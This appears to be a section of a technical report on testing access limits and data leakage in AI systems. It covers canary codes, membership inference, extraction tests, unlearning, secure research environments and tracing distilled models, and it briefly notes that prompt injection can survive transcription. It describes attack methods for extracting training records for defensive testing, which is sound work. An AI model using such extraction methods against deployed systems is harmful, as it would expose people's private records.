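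People can still be identified by their words in a transcript, and transcription does nothing to prevent prompt injection, because the transcript still contains any spoken instructions. Transcription also makes some tasks impossible. A transcript is enough for setting a timer, but a language tutor can't use one to correct pronunciation.

A general-purpose assistant may have to do both in one conversation, so its developer can't decide in advance whether to send transcripts or sound. The application could send transcripts by default and ask the user before sending sound, as a phone asks before an app uses the camera. The user would keep all of the assistant's abilities but would occasionally be interrupted.

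## Testing access limits and withdrawing access

A system's actual permissions may not match the company's access matrix, even if the matrix is good. Someone may have mistyped a rule, or an engineer may have widened a job's rights to fix a crash and never narrowed them again. Pipeline rights are fairly easy to test because a data store either accepts a request or refuses it. A trained model is harder to test because it may answer the same question differently each time and leak restricted information only occasionally.

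### Comparing rights granted with rights used

In the simplest check, a program compares each identity's rights with the access logs and lists any that the identity hasn't used over a set period, such as 90 days. If the evaluation job in the hypothetical six-job pipeline can read raw data but hasn't done so for 90 days, the engineer should probably remove that right.

Some unused rights are still necessary. Suppose the company has to restore its registry from a backup about once a year, at unpredictable times. A 90-day log has a 78% chance of containing no restoration, in which case a reviewer would suggest removing the right to perform one. If the company removed it, it would discover the mistake during the next failure. It could instead give the right to a separate recovery identity, keep that identity disabled until two people approve its use, and rehearse a recovery every few months.

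The review can also make an unnecessary right look necessary. A training job that lists every file in storage when it starts will appear to need all of them. If several jobs share a role, the review cannot show which job needs which right. The logs may also have gaps, because some storage services record individual file reads only if the customer turns that on. Before relying on the results, the engineer should open a test file and check that the log recorded the read.

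### Attempting forbidden actions

A more direct check is to run a small program under each job's identity and have it try every action in the matrix. In the invented pipeline, the 13 actions that the matrix allows should succeed and the other 59 should be refused. The program should use decoy files so that a write that wrongly succeeds does no damage. It should try the permitted actions too, because a broken network connection would also make the other 59 fail.

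If any of the 59 attempts succeeds, something is wrong. If all are refused, the stores were blocking direct requests on the day of the test, but a job might still be able to edit its own access list, take on another job's role or find another job's password on a shared machine. The tester has to try these too.

The same program can measure how quickly the company can withdraw a right. The engineer removes the right at noon and repeats the request every minute. If tokens last an hour, the store may accept requests until 1 p.m. If a request succeeds at 1:10, some part of the system is still relying on an old access decision.

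### Tracing one released model

The auditor should choose a model that customers are using, preferably at random, and work backwards:

1. Compute the fingerprint of the deployed file and find the matching entry in the registry.
2. Find the test results for that fingerprint and the person who approved the release.
3. Find the training run that produced the file, including its code, its settings and any existing model it started from.
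4. Find the dataset snapshot, the source of each part and the permissions that applied at the time.
5. Check that each approver had the authority to approve the change and had not also made it.

If the audit trail has a gap, the company doesn't know exactly what data the model was trained on or who released it. A complete trail shows that the records agree with one another, but they could all omit the same thing. For example, if a training job read an extra folder without recording it, the trail would still look complete, so the auditor should compare the recorded inputs with the storage logs.

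An auditor can also rerun the pipeline. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) advises research organisations to store a snapshot of the software behind each released model for this purpose. The new weights may not exactly match the originals, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order. A large difference in test scores would suggest that the snapshot is incomplete.

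The company should also be able to trace forwards from one document to every model trained on it. It will need a list of those models if someone withdraws the document.

### Planting strings in a restricted domain

A log cannot show which training records influenced a model's answer. Testers can get some evidence by planting unique strings, known as canaries, in the training data and trying to extract them from the trained model.

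Suppose the company has trained one model on all its documents and taught it to withhold finance information from everyone outside the finance team. Before training, a tester added 300 memos to the finance domain, each pairing an invented project name with a random eight-digit code. She now logs in as an engineer, who has no access to finance documents, and asks for each code once. A guess has a one-in-100-million chance of being right, so a single correct code is almost certainly a leak.

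Even if no code appears, the leak rate may be above zero. With a leak rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest leak rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence, about 3/*n* (the rule of three). For 300 trials, the limit is about 1%. If 40 engineers each asked ten such questions a day, a 1% rate would mean an average of four leaks a day. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 trials without a leak.

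The limit covers only questions like the ones in the test. Asking for one code 300 times would measure the risk to that code only. A test that asked for 300 codes in the same words would give little evidence about other wordings, and an attacker will look for one that works.

The tester also has to ask the same questions from a finance account. Suppose that account gets only 30 of the 300 codes. The model probably never memorised the other 270, so it could not have leaked them to the engineer. Only 30 trials therefore tested the access limit, and their results are consistent with a leak rate as high as about 10%.

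Noor and colleagues' experiments with repeated phone numbers and email addresses suggest that repeating each code in more documents makes the test more sensitive. The tester should vary the number of copies, since real secrets also appear different numbers of times. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) that such tests still rely on the real records at risk behaving like the planted ones.

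Planted codes test for copying, but Bob's pay policy could leak as a paraphrase. The tester can also plant invented policies and decide the content of each by coin flip. For example, a flip could decide whether staff who move to a certain office gain or lose an allowance. If nothing has leaked, answers obtained through an engineer's account should be right about half the time. With 100 policies, a score of 59 or more would occur by chance in fewer than 5% of tests, so it would be reasonable evidence of a leak.

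Modular models allow a stricter test. With everything else fixed, an engineer should get exactly the same probabilities whether or not the company has installed the finance expert. Any difference violates non-interference. This comparison would miss any influence finance data had on the router during training. To catch that, the tester would have to retrain the system with altered finance documents.

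### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A model usually predicts text it has trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't. Some text is easy to predict anyway, so the strongest tests train many reference models, some with the record and some without, and compare the model's predictions on that record with each group's.

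The fact that a person's record was in a model's training data can be private. DARE UK gives the example of a model that predicts the results of cancer treatment. Everyone whose record was used to train it must have had cancer, so an attacker who confirms that a politician's record was included learns the politician's diagnosis.

Brännvall and colleagues calculate how much leakage such a test can miss. Suppose it examines 1,000 training records and wrongly flags one record in 1,000. One flag is then likely by chance, so the tester needs at least four as evidence of leakage. To have a 95% chance of getting four, about seven records must leak, even if the test catches every one of them. If it catches only one leaking record in ten, about 68 must leak, so a clean result can leave dozens of people exposed.

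An average can also understate the risk to the most exposed people. In one experiment that Brännvall and colleagues cite, a test with a false alarm rate of 0.1% identified 4% of the training records overall, but it identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

### Doubts about membership tests on large models

Membership tests have performed poorly on large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked whether this was because earlier tests were weak or because the models reveal little about membership. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on subsets of a public collection of web text.

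Each test's score is the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When each model saw its training text once, as is common in large training runs, the highest score was 0.699, on a model with 85 million weights, and the score on the largest model was 0.553. The strong test beat guessing, but tests that save compute by not training reference models often do not.

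Some earlier studies reported scores of about 0.8 for membership tests, but many used text published after the model's training as their unseen examples. A test could then score well by telling old text from new. Brännvall and colleagues describe a study of eight published collections in which a method that did not use the model at all beat the membership tests. Developers can avoid this problem by setting aside a random part of the data before training to serve as the unseen examples.

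These results give some reassurance about large models trained once on huge datasets. FCAI's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* (2025) reports that larger datasets make training records harder to identify, though removing almost all of the risk would take impractically large ones. The results are less reassuring about fine-tuning, because the datasets are small and developers often train on them several times. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A fine-tuned model may therefore not be safe even if the model it started from scored close to 0.5.

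Passing a membership test is also weak evidence about extraction, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two. To test extraction, the tester gives the model the opening of each restricted document from an uncleared account and checks whether it produces the rest. She should also try similar documents that were not in the training data, as Cooper and colleagues propose. If customers may fine-tune the model, she should repeat the test after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning brought out hidden passages from books in experiments by Liu and colleagues.

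### How secure research environments review models

Hospitals and statistics offices often let researchers analyse personal records only inside a secure research environment. Researchers work on machines that block downloads, and staff check each table or graph before it leaves. A trained model is hard to check this way, because nobody can tell by reading millions of weights whether they contain a patient's data.

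In 2022, a British project called GRAIMatter proposed a way to check models, which DARE UK published. Members of the team had earlier interviewed staff at 20 environments and found that none had a mature process. The proposal begins before the research does, with the staff setting aside some data that the researchers never receive. When the researchers ask to take a model out, the staff:

- run it on the data they set aside, to confirm that it does what the researchers say;
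- check that the file is of an approved type and much smaller than the training data, so that it can't hold a full copy;
- read the training code for attempts to hide records in the model;
- simulate membership attacks and attempts to infer missing details about a person, without relying only on average results.

Some simpler kinds of model need extra care because they store actual training records to work. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, classifies a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its stored records. If the checks are inconclusive, the environment can keep the model on a secure service and limit who may query it and how often. DARE UK recommends that an outside party test those limits.

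Four years later, practice still varies widely. According to its policy of 21 May 2026, UK LLC, which gives researchers access to linked records from long-running population studies, does not allow any AI model to leave its environment, and researchers may not bring one in. The University of Dundee, which led GRAIMatter, can release models, but staff can refuse a release after a risk assessment and a technical assessment. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* explains that moving a model between two projects inside the Dundee environment counts as both an exit and an entry, so it needs a request for each. Findata, the Finnish authority for reusing health data, has applicants complete a form with 28 questions, and only one question is about attack tests, Brännvall and colleagues report.

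UK LLC's ban gives the strongest protection, but *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) points out that other researchers can't reproduce a result if the model behind it can never leave. UK LLC describes its policy as cautious and expects to review it.

Newer guidance aims to match checks to risk. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out 28 recommendations across a project's life and assigns each one to a role, such as researcher or output checker. It sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. Version 2.0 of DARE UK's *Standardised Architecture for Trusted Research Environments (SATRE)*, a specification for building and assessing these environments, also covers the control of AI outputs.

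In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines that call for testing before an organisation treats a model as anonymous. Brännvall and colleagues object that the draft doesn't say how to design such a test or how far to trust its result. They want testers to try each method first on models with known leaks, then report the smallest leak it can reliably find. They also want someone independent of the release decision to run the test. This seems right, because failing to find a leak means very little unless the reader knows which leaks the test could have found.

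### Removing data from a trained model

An administrator can sometimes withdraw a person's access to a model just by deleting their name from a list. It is harder to withdraw data the model has already been trained on, because deleting a salary spreadsheet, for example, doesn't change the model's weights.

The most reliable remedy is to train a new model without the spreadsheet. This is expensive for a large model, so some developers divide the training data into parts, train a separate piece of the model on each, and retrain only the piece trained on the withdrawn record. With 20 equal parts, one request requires retraining on 5% of the data, but 20 requests spread at random would affect about 13 of the parts. Dividing the data also reduces accuracy on complex tasks.

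Even complete retraining can expose records that were previously safe. In a study that Brännvall and colleagues describe, researchers removed the 10% of records most exposed to a membership test and trained new models on the rest. Some of the remaining records then became exposed, probably because a record stands out more once the most unusual ones are gone. The company should therefore test the new model from scratch instead of relying on the old result.

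If the data belongs to a domain with its own expert or adapter, the company can remove that module in seconds. The removal is complete only if the domain's data influenced nothing else, such as a jointly trained router or a merged adapter. It also removes everything the module learned, so withdrawing one document from a set of 5,000 means retraining the module or losing what it learned from the other 4,999.

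### Whether unlearned material returns

Unlearning means editing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. One common method trains the model to do badly on the unwanted text while still doing well on everything else. This takes much less compute than retraining, but the company then has to check whether the information is gone or the model has only stopped producing it.

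Recent experiments suggest that knowledge suppressed after training often remains in the model. Two 2025 studies described earlier, *Beyond Data Filtering* and *Deep Ignorance*, found that fine-tuning restores knowledge of a subject much sooner when developers suppress it after training than when they delete the weights that hold it or keep it out of the training data. Both studies measured knowledge of a whole subject, and a single record might be easier to remove. Liu and colleagues' 2026 results with books also suggest that suppressed knowledge remains, though they concern text hidden by safety training rather than unlearned text.

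The company can use the planted codes to check this. It unlearns all 300 and confirms that the finance account can no longer get any of them. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model on 100 of the memos and asks for the other 200 codes. Because the codes are random, the 100 memos contain no information about the other 200. If the model produces any of the 200, those codes must have survived in the weights. If it produces none, the true return rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three, and a different kind of fine-tuning might recover codes that this one didn't.

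Average results are especially misleading for unlearning, because a request to forget usually concerns one person. Brännvall and colleagues cite an evaluation that found common tests overstate how well unlearning protects people, because attackers who tailor their methods to each record do considerably better. With two recent unlearning methods, leakage also rose for more than half of the records that remained. Unlearning may be useful as a stopgap while a company prepares to retrain, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as equivalent to deletion.

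### Finding copies, distilled models and saved answers

Fixing the main model does not change the files and systems derived from it. A forward trace shows where to find those files and systems. In its principles for machine-learning security, the NCSC recommends that organisations document each asset throughout its life and decommission it properly at the end.

| What may still hold the data | What the company can do |
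|---|---|
| Checkpoints, backups and compressed versions | Delete them, or restrict them to people who may read the withdrawn data |
| Merged adapters | Merge them again without the withdrawn one |
| Models trained on the old model's answers | Retrain them, or give them the same restrictions as the old model |
| Saved answers, conversation logs and hidden states | Delete those produced by the old version |
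| Weights on customers' machines | Ask for deletion, with no way to be sure |

Saved answers are easy to overlook when withdrawing access. An application may store the answer to a common question and reuse it for days to save computing power. An engineer could then receive a stored finance figure after the company had replaced the model that produced it. The company can find and delete the affected answers if it labels each saved answer with the model version and the user's permissions.

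Distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's answers, may belong to people the original model's developer doesn't know. In February 2026, Anthropic described campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, according to Brännvall and colleagues. Accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a limit of 1,000 per account might have stopped very few exchanges. Closing the accounts ends the collection, but the imitator keeps the answers already received.

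Since nobody can recall published weights, Brännvall and colleagues suggest testing them against a stronger attacker than the developer expects. Such a test covers attackers who know more than expected, but perhaps not better attack methods invented later. Differential privacy also protects against future methods, but it reduces accuracy somewhat.

Deleting the training data too early can make the model harder to check. A year after a hospital releases a model, a patient might ask it to erase her record. The hospital can learn little about her from its earlier test, which covered thousands of patients, and it can't repeat the test without the original data. The hospital should therefore run its tests, including those on the most exposed records, before it deletes the source data, and keep the report.
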